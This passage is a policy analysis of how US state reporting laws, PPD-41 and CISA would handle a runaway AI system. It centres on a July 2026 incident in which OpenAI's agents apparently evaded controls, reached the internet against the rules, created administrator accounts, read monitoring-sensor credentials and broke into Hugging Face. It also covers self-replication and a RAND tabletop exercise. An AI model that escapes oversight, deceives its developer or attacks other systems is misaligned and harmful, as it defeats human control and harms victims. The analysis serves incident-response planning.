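Federal law does not appear to have displaced any of the three state laws. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal a state law on its own. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. When Covino and colleagues wrote about the July incident, they found no federal requirement for companies to report incidents with their internal models. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal reporting duty.

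### From the state offices to federal agencies

All three states allow, but don't require, their officials to forward incident reports to federal agencies. In California and Illinois, officials deciding whether to forward a report must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York lets its office weigh the same risks, along with how severe the incident is, whether danger continues and whether other agencies need to coordinate.

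These conditions suit a report that sits in a file for months better than they suit an emergency, because a state official has to make a judgment about trade secrets before the FBI sees anything. The laws set no deadline for that judgment and do not name a federal agency to receive the report. It is unclear whether California has made its own arrangement with the FBI or CISA. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. Covino and colleagues want standard protocols that specify who receives a report and when, and more capacity at state and federal agencies to verify reports.

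Under New York's law, if the federal government creates an equivalent reporting system, the state may let developers use it instead of reporting to the state. Those developers would have to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California and Illinois also provide for accepting a federal equivalent, though Illinois would accept only one that includes independent audits.

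The public won't see individual reports, because all three laws exempt them from public records requests. New York extends the exemption to copies it sends to other government bodies. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies for California's governor and legislators may omit information that companies describe as trade secrets. The first annual summary from California's emergency office to the Legislature is due on January 1, 2027, but it will combine incidents and leave out names. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

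Employees can also report directly to federal agencies. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who believed an employer was hiding such a danger could therefore call the FBI without waiting for the company or the state. California's protection doesn't cover outside companies that evaluate models, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

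New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register a main contact and two backups. The main contact will receive inquiries about the law from state officials or other government bodies. An agency with evidence against a particular developer's agents would then have a better chance of reaching someone at the company quickly.

### The federal law for critical infrastructure

Once the rule implementing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) takes effect, covered organizations will have to report a serious cyber incident directly to CISA, a federal agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

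The duty to report depends on what happened to the victim's systems, not on who or what caused it. A power company wouldn't have to prove that an AI agent had broken in, or that anyone had lost control of it. The law is therefore more likely than the state laws to produce an early report about a runaway AI system, although CISA might at first mistake the incident for an ordinary hack.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It then aimed for September 2026 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026) and missed that too. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber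 Incident Reporting Rules*).

The draft of the final rule isn't public, so it's unclear who will have to report. The 2024 proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow it. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the final rule might cover Hugging Face, OpenAI or the large cloud companies.

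Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The Education Department would probably have had to report if the agents that tried to hack its website had succeeded, but Hugging Face did not have to report an actual break-in.

### Voluntary reports

Anyone can report an incident to the FBI or CISA, even if no law requires it. A victim that wants an investigation would normally go to the FBI, and one that wants technical help would go to CISA. CISA also compares reports from different organizations to spot wider campaigns and warn other likely targets. That could help if an AI agent is breaking into several companies and none of them knows about the other break-ins.

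CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on November 9, 2026. According to Mascellino, it covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these categories is specifically for an AI system acting without human direction. A victim would probably report such a system as hacking, while its developer might see it as an insider threat. CISA could then receive two seemingly unrelated reports of one incident, although dates, network addresses and stolen credentials might connect them.

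Companies often hesitate to report because they fear lawsuits or leaks. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure through its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program. A separate 2015 law gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until January 30, 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew the law for another ten years, according to Geller (2026), *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. A company's lawyers are likely to be more cautious about calling CISA if the liability protection might lapse.

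### Would the July 2026 incident have triggered a report?

Covino and colleagues conclude that the July incident "likely falls below" the reporting thresholds in all three states, but they don't check it against each condition in the definition. Doing so mostly supports their conclusion, although the deception condition makes the case closer than their memo suggests.

OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer, and its models as frontier models. The conditions on stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and nobody is known to have been. The agents did two of the things on the law's list for catastrophic harm: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But no public estimate puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report under this condition only if a much smaller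 harm could count as a catastrophic risk coming true, which is a strained reading.

The deception condition does not require injury or a minimum amount of damage. The agents clearly subverted OpenAI's controls when they reached the internet against the rules, created administrator accounts and read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. It is less certain that they deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw is not deception in the ordinary sense, though using a stolen login comes closer because it makes one user look like another. Agents were later found to have used anonymity tools on a German wiki, which would be stronger evidence of deception if those tools also hid the activity from OpenAI.

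OpenAI could also argue that the evaluation was designed to produce this behavior, since OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards and asked them to hack. That argument looks weak because OpenAI was not testing whether they would take over its own servers or attack another company.

The condition also requires the behavior to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a reasonable case that the incident did, because an agent that breaks into one company unsupervised could presumably break into a hospital or a power company. But the developer makes the first judgment, and OpenAI could have decided in good faith that the incident didn't qualify. A state attorney general might find it hard to prove otherwise.

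If the deception condition applied, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force in July, so their column shows what a 72-hour rule would have required.

| Possible date of discovery | California deadline (15 days) | New York and Illinois deadline (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: responders see agents exchanging messages and moving through the network | July 12 | June 30 |
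| July 5: responders find an unauthorized administrator account | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 19: monitoring tool detects agents breaking into more internal systems | August 3 | July 22 |

Counting from the latest discovery date, even the 72-hour deadline falls after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21. A report by June 30 could have been much more useful. If the state had forwarded it promptly, the FBI would already have known that OpenAI had agents evading its controls when Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown AI system. The FBI might then have asked OpenAI to check its agents several days before OpenAI made the connection itself. However, a short summary might not have been enough to prompt that request, and California would not have had to forward it.

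It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report in California. If it did, the emergency office's first annual summary might include the incident, but without OpenAI's name.

Under CIRCIA, whether Hugging Face had to report to CISA would depend mainly on whether the final rule covers the company. If it does, and the company reasonably believed by July 13 that a serious incident had occurred, its report would have been due by July 16. The company said publicly on that day that it had gone to law enforcement, so the main difference would have been that CISA received a report too. OpenAI might also have had to report as a victim, since its agents had broken into its own systems. If both companies had reported, CISA could have matched their reports.

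## Deciding which agency leads

Once the FBI or CISA hears about a runaway AI system, a presidential directive from 2016 assigns the roles. The Justice Department leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads technical help for victims, and the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work. None of the three commands the others, and the White House settles their disagreements.

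President Obama issued *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41) on July 26, 2016. MeriTalk reported that his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?"

### What counts as a cyber incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The definition does not require a human attacker, and the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network without being told to therefore still causes a cyber incident.

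A runaway system that hasn't broken into anything is harder to classify as a cyber incident. If an open-weight model copied itself onto cloud servers it had rented and paid for, it would not have exposed anyone's data or disabled anyone's computers. Officials who wanted to act would have to argue that it was about to do one or the other.

PPD-41 names lead agencies only for a significant cyber incident, meaning one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to Americans' public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Related incidents can be counted together, so an AI agent that did a little damage at each of a hundred companies could meet this test. The test is much easier to meet than the state reporting laws' standard for a catastrophic risk. Officials could have argued that the July 2026 break-in qualified because it harmed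 public confidence, but the damage was small and they could reasonably have decided otherwise.

Agencies also rate incidents on a severity scale from 0 to 5. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft of the government's plan for applying PPD-41. Under the draft, federal coordination can begin at Level 2, and an incident counts as significant at Level 3 or above. The scale is qualitative, so no fixed number of infected machines moves an incident up a level. The agencies on a White House committee called the Cyber Response Group choose the level by consensus, and the National Security Council (NSC) decides if they disagree.

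A separate law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director, a White House official. The Secretary must first find that other available resources would likely be insufficient. The declaration makes a special response fund available and lasts 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.

### How the agencies divide the work

| Type of work | Who leads | What they do | Example with a runaway AI system |
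|---|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint cyber task force | Investigate, collect evidence, identify the source and disrupt it | Find out whose agent it is |
| Asset response | DHS, through CISA | Help victims protect and repair their systems, and warn others at risk | Help a company find what the agent left behind |
| Intelligence support | Director of National Intelligence, through a cyber threat center | Combine intelligence and identify what is still unknown | Look for signs of copies on foreign servers |
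| Managing the effects on a federal agency | The affected agency | Keep its own services running | Restore a department's website |

The directive originally gave asset response to an older DHS center, but CISA has since taken over that role. The division of work has two exceptions. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on military networks, with Cyber Command in the lead under the 2024 draft. The Director of National Intelligence manages both on the intelligence agencies' networks.

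A private victim manages the effects on its own business. Hugging Face, for instance, rebuilt its own machines in July 2026. PPD-41 would not have given that job to CISA even during a full federal response.

Investigation and recovery are meant to happen at the same time, and they can conflict. If an AI system has copied itself onto machines at several companies, the FBI might want to leave one copy running to see which other machines it contacts. The company that owns the machine would want the copy removed, and CISA would be there to help. PPD-41 directs responders to balance the needs of an investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal operations, which leaves them to settle each case as it arises.

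The first agency to learn of any cyber incident, significant or not, must also "rapidly notify" the other relevant agencies. The FBI should therefore have told CISA about the attack on Hugging Face if it considered CISA's help relevant, but the public record doesn't show whether the FBI notified CISA.

### The coordination group

In a significant incident, the agencies coordinate mainly through a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The three lead agencies normally belong to it, along with the departments responsible for any affected industries, such as the Energy Department for power companies. The group can also include other agencies, state governments, foreign partners and private companies.

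The NSC's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group can order the creation of a coordination group, and any two agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group can request one. The government must form one if a significant incident affects an infrastructure operator that DHS has listed because a cyber incident there could have catastrophic regional or national effects. A runaway AI system inside a small software company probably wouldn't trigger that requirement, but one inside a large electricity company might.

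The group plans and shares information, but it can't give orders. Each agency keeps its legal powers and control of its staff and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. If the FBI and CISA disagreed about whether to leave a copy running, they would take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group.

According to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the Cyber Response Group generally includes the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, plus the FBI, NSA, CIA and several other bodies. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is part of the Commerce Department and has no seat of its own. Commerce could bring in CAISI's staff if someone thought to include them.

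No public account of the July 2026 break-in mentions a coordination group.

### Who coordinates from the White House

The Cyber Response Group sets policy for a response and passes the hardest questions up to the NSC, which the president chairs. The National Cyber Director has a separate White House office. Sean Cairncross left that post in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). The White House announced his replacement, who needs Senate confirmation, in *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026).

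Until then, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton is also to run the office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). President Trump had already put Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

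Having Clayton in all three jobs might speed up decisions, because Clayton could connect intelligence about an AI system with the White House and the AI companies. But Clayton also leads one of the three parts of the response under PPD-41. If the FBI or CISA disagreed with the intelligence agencies, the head of one side would also be in charge of the White House office that is supposed to take an overall view.

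The task force's announced job is to coordinate the government's "engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, which is different from running an emergency response. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible part in the task force. If AI companies get used to dealing with the task force, they may call it first in an emergency, and CISA might learn of the emergency late.

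### Is the directive still in force?

PPD-41 still appears to be in force. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that moved responsibility for disaster preparedness toward the states and started a review of many federal response policies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that PPD-41 was not on the list for review and concluded that the policy for significant cyber incidents would not change. No public order since then appears to have revoked or replaced PPD-41, though a president can change such a directive at any time without asking Congress.

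The plan for carrying out the directive is out of date. Obama's annex ordered DHS to write a national plan within 180 days, and the government first published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, according to CISA (2023). The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a new version, which CISA (2023) scheduled for the end of 2024. CISA released a draft for public comment that December. It had closed the comment period by August 2025 but does not appear to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan seems to remain the official one.

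The 2024 draft doesn't mention AI, so it has no instructions for an AI system acting without a human attacker. PPD-41 and its annex don't mention AI either. The 2016 plan is unlikely to cover this case, since it came out years before AI agents could break into computers by themselves. Parts of the 2024 draft assume there is a culprit. For example, one listed activity is to identify the "perpetrating threat actors" so that police can pursue or prosecute them. With a runaway AI system, investigators might find a negligent company or a careless user, or nobody who had committed a crime.

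According to the draft, the agencies also still needed a process for scoring the severity of incidents, training and exercises for the people involved, and a document explaining how to set up and run a coordination group. The 2016 annex had required DHS and the Justice Department to write such a document. They may have written one that needed replacing, but eight years later the agencies had no current version they were satisfied with.

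### When FEMA would come in

The cyber plan covers only the cyber part of an incident. If an AI system caused physical harm, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), also part of DHS, could coordinate federal disaster help under the National Response Framework, the government's general guide to emergencies. The cyber coordination group would then form a combined group with whoever was managing the physical effects.

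Suppose an AI agent disabled the pumps of a city's water system. CISA would help the utility get the agent off its computers, and the FBI would try to find out where it came from. The Environmental Protection Agency would contribute its knowledge of water systems. FEMA and the state would work to get drinking water to residents. FEMA's job would be much the same if a flood had stopped the pumps, so FEMA could start before anyone knew an AI system was responsible.

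The rules for this part of the response are less settled than PPD-41. Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* explains that the 2025 order put the main directives on domestic emergencies and national preparedness under review. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected the review to affect the draft cyber plan, which relies on both. Giving states more responsibility might work for a storm in one region, but it would be harder if an AI system were disrupting water or power in many states at once, because states could not easily lend each other staff they needed themselves.

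### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The research organization RAND has tested how senior officials might handle an emergency of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the NSC's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

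In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

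The four groups had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. One group consisted entirely of officials. RAND invited current officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The list does not include Justice, which would lead the investigation, or Homeland Security, which would lead the help for victims, although former officials from either may have taken part.

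Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected source | Response participants favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks around the world | Essential partner |

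The United States could not easily send forces toward Taiwan while asking China to help it shut down networks. If officials wrongly blamed China for an attack by a runaway AI system, they might start a military crisis with a country whose help they needed, and the system would keep spreading in the meantime. Participants wanted a way to identify the source quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also suggested setting up a private channel to China before an emergency.

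The exercise's design partly explains this result, since the researchers withheld the culprit in the first half and made China a plausible suspect. The exercise tested the judgment of people playing cabinet members, not whether FBI investigators or CISA's technical staff could do their jobs. Even so, the July 2026 case suggests that the uncertainty was realistic. Nine days passed before Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it, longer than the week between the two halves of the exercise. If those agents had disabled a power grid, officials could have spent more than a week wondering whether a foreign government was responsible.

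Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data center would also cut off its ordinary customers, so officials might still regret isolating one that wasn't compromised.

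In the second half, participants wanted to attack the AI agents but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group noted that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet systems officials would need to coordinate a response. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage. They wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down affected systems and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

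### A developer who is both suspect and helper

PPD-41 was written with separate victims and attackers in mind, but a company whose AI system escapes may be both. In July 2026, OpenAI was a victim of its own agents and the source of the attack on Hugging Face, and it held the logs that could explain both incidents.

The FBI might need to preserve those logs as evidence against the company. Responders would also need the company's engineers to explain how the system behaves and help them stop it. RAND's participants likewise expected responders to depend on companies, because most people with advanced AI skills work in the private sector. A developer that fears prosecution may insist that its lawyers review every answer, which would slow the search for the copies.

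Under PPD-41, federal responders should generally let an affected company decide when to notify other victims and the public. This protects an ordinary victim's privacy and reputation. If responders extended it to the developer of a runaway system, the developer could delay warnings to people its own system had harmed. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the break-ins at other services a week after it announced the one at Hugging Face. The government can make its own announcement if it has a strong reason to, but the directive has no specific rule for a company that is both a victim and the developer of the system that caused the harm.

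Officials could decide case by case whether to invite the developer into the coordination group. The CISA draft allows companies to take part only in limited circumstances. One workable arrangement might be for the company's engineers to help CISA with the cleanup while a separate FBI team secures the evidence. The two teams would have to agree in advance on what they could share.

### Can the agencies decide fast enough?

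PPD-41 sets no deadline for rating an incident or forming a coordination group, and a self-replicating AI system could spread far while officials did either. In tests by Air and colleagues, a chain of copies reached three more countries in under three hours. If more than a dozen agencies have to agree on a severity level, the facts may have changed by the time they finish.

PPD-41 leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, so the FBI can open an investigation and CISA can help a victim that accepts its help before anyone has agreed on the incident's severity level. Delay matters more for choices that involve several agencies, such as whether to ask a large cloud company to disconnect its customers or to call on Cyber Command. The directive requires agencies to prepare procedures for working faster when an incident exceeds their normal capacity. These should name a trained senior official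 to represent the agency, which would at least save agencies from searching for the right person in the first hours.

### The case for keeping the existing structure

There is a good case that responding to a runaway AI system doesn't require a new chain of command. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident already covers incidents without a human attacker, and a coordination group can bring in CAISI, an AI company or a foreign government under existing rules. CISA's draft describes the plan as "a flexible structure" because every incident is different. Creating a new lead agency would take time, and its staff would still need the FBI's investigators and CISA's technical teams.

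Flexibility helps less with the decisions that RAND's participants found hard. A coordination group can assemble the right people, but they would still be working out for the first time, during an emergency, when to isolate a data center, how far to trust the developer, and what to tell China while the source was uncertain. The 2024 draft allows CISA to write extra plans for specific kinds of emergency, so the agency could prepare one for runaway AI systems without a new directive from the president. Such a plan could name the official who calls the developer and list the steps for agencies to take before they know who is responsible.

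## How CISA helps victims contain an intrusion

CISA can help a company find a runaway AI system on its network and remove it, and can warn other organizations that the system might reach next. CISA needs the company's consent to help, and can't force it to disconnect anything. Only federal civilian agencies have to obey CISA's security directives. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, and it is already responding to a wave of intrusions by people using AI attack tools.

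### What CISA does after a call

CISA can't send a team to everyone who calls, so it first has to judge how urgent each case is. A hospital whose equipment was failing would come ahead of a software company that had already repaired its servers. This ranking makes sense for ordinary break-ins but could mislead responders when the intruder is an AI agent. By July 16, 2026, Hugging Face had cleaned up its network and would have looked like a low priority. Three days later, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems. CISA would need to check whether the source of an attack was still active, even if the caller was safe.

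Under the law, CISA provides technical help and "incident response capabilities" to federal and other organizations "upon request", according to GovInfo, the government's online library of laws. CISA's staff can study a victim's logs and copies of its disks, work out how the intruder got in, and advise which accounts to lock and which machines to isolate. The victim decides what CISA may examine and whether to follow its advice. A company worried about trade secrets or lawsuits can limit CISA's access or refuse its help.

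CISA's staff also do threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that haven't set off an alarm. To find an AI agent, they might look for large unexplained files, steady GPU use at odd hours, or small programs that keep contacting an outside server. Hunting would matter even after a victim thought the agent had gone, because the agent might have left behind keys that let other agents back in, as happened at OpenAI in July. Since 2021, CISA has been able to hunt on federal civilian networks without permission from the agencies that run them, but it still needs a private company's consent to hunt on that company's network.

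CISA can use what it learns from one victim to warn others. It publishes alerts, contacts organizations directly and runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary program that sends technical signs of an attack straight from one participant's computers to another's. These signs can include a malicious website or a new hacking technique, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Some signs of an attack by a self-replicating AI system would go out of date quickly, because its copies can differ from each other. A warning about the flaw the copies were exploiting, or the server that supplied their weights, would probably stay useful longer.

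When an incident affects many companies, CISA can bring them together through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry for planning and responding to attacks. In June 2024, the collaborative ran the government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA reported that more than 50 experts from organizations including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the FBI and NSA took part in the four-hour session. Many of these organizations would have to work together against a self-replicating AI system. The exercise simulated an incident involving an AI-enabled system, which one participant described as the compromise of a critical AI system. As far as CISA's account shows, it did not cover an AI system that was itself the intruder. CISA used the exercise to help develop an AI collaboration playbook, which it published in 2025.

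### What CISA can order

| Tool | Who has to comply | What CISA can require |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | Federal civilian agencies | Urgent action, including disconnecting systems |
| Binding operational directive | Federal civilian agencies | Security measures such as fixing certain flaws by a deadline |
| Administrative subpoena | Companies that can identify the owner of a vulnerable system, such as internet providers | Information that identifies the owner |
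| Alert or technical advice | Nobody | Nothing |

Emergency directives can work quickly. In December 2020, after hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks, CISA issued one on a Sunday night. Agencies had to disconnect the affected software immediately and report back by noon on Monday. CISA could do something similar if a runaway AI system got into several departments.

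These powers apply only to the civilian government. GovInfo's *Definitions* (2020) defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency". CISA can't use one on national security systems, according to another part of the code on GovInfo, and military and intelligence networks have their own authorities. An emergency directive can cover a system that a contractor runs for a civilian agency. CISA could therefore direct an agency to have its cloud servers taken offline, but it couldn't do the same for servers that the same cloud company rents to everyone else.

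CISA may find a vulnerable machine on the internet and know its network address but not its owner. If the flaw relates to critical infrastructure, CISA can subpoena an internet provider for the owner's identity and then warn the owner. The subpoena doesn't let CISA enter the machine or force the owner to fix it. The subpoena power also excludes home computers, household routers and other personal devices, which a self-replicating AI built from small models might use. It might not cover a copy on a properly secured rented server either, because there would be no vulnerability to report.

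CISA appears to have no power to make a private company disconnect a system. The laws on helping companies repeatedly use the words "upon request", including for the warnings and crisis support described in Counsel Stack's *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*. If a company left an infected server running, CISA could keep trying to persuade the company to disconnect it, warn the organizations it was attacking, or bring in the FBI. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers that CISA now lacks.

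### The 2015 information-sharing law

CISA depends on cooperation, so it matters whether companies feel safe telling each other and the government what they have seen. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, gives them legal protection for doing so.

Suppose a cloud company finds copies of an AI system on its customers' machines and tells its competitors which address the copies contact. The law shields the company from lawsuits over sharing the address if it follows the law's rules, which include removing personal information. An antitrust exemption also lets competitors exchange such information. Federal and state disclosure laws don't apply to what the company shares, and the government's use of it for regulatory enforcement is limited. The company has no duty to share anything, and recipients have no duty to act on the warning, as the law firm Mayer Brown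 (2025) points out.

The law protects the sharing of information, but not the conduct that the information describes. If OpenAI gave CISA technical details of how its agents got into Hugging Face, the law might protect that disclosure, but it wouldn't stop Hugging Face from suing over the break-in. A developer's lawyers might therefore still hesitate to let it share such details.

How far the law protects a company that acts against an intruder is less clear. The Congressional Research Service lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities with liability protection. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) cites the specific section and takes a narrower view, that companies have protection for monitoring their systems but not for operating defensive measures. The narrower reading is safer to plan around. A cloud company that cut off an innocent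 customer by mistake might have to rely on its contract with that customer for protection, rather than on the law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was still in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11. After lapsing and being briefly revived in late 2025, it expired again for a few days until a funding bill enacted on February 3, 2026, extended it through September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

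A longer renewal of the information sharing law has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

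The effect of another lapse is hard to predict. The Congressional Research Service warns that without the law's explicit permissions, companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, has not seen "too much change" so far. But Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. An AI company with no existing sharing arrangement could face the same uncertainty, and its lawyers would have to decide during the emergency whether it could share information.

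The law doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel believes its definitions could already cover much of what companies would need to share about AI threats, though he would like Congress to update them.

### The December 2026 guidance on AI-driven intrusions

CISA's latest advice on containing intrusions that use AI agents is *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30. The "frameworks" are tools such as Artex and Cairn, which let a person choose a target and leave AI agents to carry out much of the attack. The alert is about people misusing these tools, not about AI systems that have escaped control. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes separate guidance from October that does cover rogue agents.

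Much of the December advice would still help against a runaway AI system, because the victim has to defend the same machines. CISA found that the tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. The right-hand column below applies CISA's advice to a runaway system.

| What CISA recommends | How it could help against a runaway AI system |
|---|---|
| Take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch the riskiest flaws first | The system has fewer ways in |
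| Use login methods that resist phishing, and give each account only the access it needs | A stolen login is harder to get and opens less |
| Divide the network into separate parts | An agent can't move as easily from one machine to the next |
| Keep logs on a separate, protected system | An agent with administrator rights can't easily erase its tracks |
| Watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic | Staff may notice an agent at work or a transfer of weights |
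| Name people who can carry out preapproved, tested containment steps | They can isolate machines without waiting for a meeting |
| Practice saving disk images and the contents of memory | Investigators may be able to tell which model was running |

Preapproval is probably the most useful of these in a fast incident. A night-shift engineer may see that a server is attacking others but not dare to disconnect it, because that would also shut down the company's website. If managers have already decided when the website can go offline, the engineer can act at once. The company also needs to test the disconnection beforehand, in case it breaks something more important.

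Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, highlights CISA's advice on advance authorization. CISA urges organizations to start on all of its advice "immediately" but sets no time limit for containing an intrusion, so an organization following the alert would have to choose its own. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alarms is one possible model, though a self-replicating system might make a new copy in that time.

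For private companies, the entire alert is advice. It refers readers to BOD 26-04, a directive on security updates that federal civilian agencies must follow and other organizations can use as a guide.

### How many victims CISA could help

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Those figures suggest that a little over 2,000 remained. Those who left include David Stern, the main figure behind a program that notifies organizations about ransomware threats. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work.

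"We are about half-staffed from what we need to be," Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said of CISA in June, promising to fill about 600 jobs. In September, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that these hires would rebuild core teams but replace only about a quarter of the people who had left. New employees also need time to learn the job.

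CISA's funding is also uncertain. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cutting $491 million from the agency's budget of roughly $3 billion, and Roll Call reports that the White House and Congress have continued to fight over its funding. Daniel blames lower staffing and spending for a drop in the number of alerts CISA sends. That drop matters because alerts are the one form of help CISA can give to thousands of organizations at once.

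CISA has tried to make better use of the people it has. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) described a move in June toward "ruthless" prioritization. DiMolfetta's *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (2026) reported that in November CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. Such planning could help CISA decide more quickly whom to help first, but it can't add staff.

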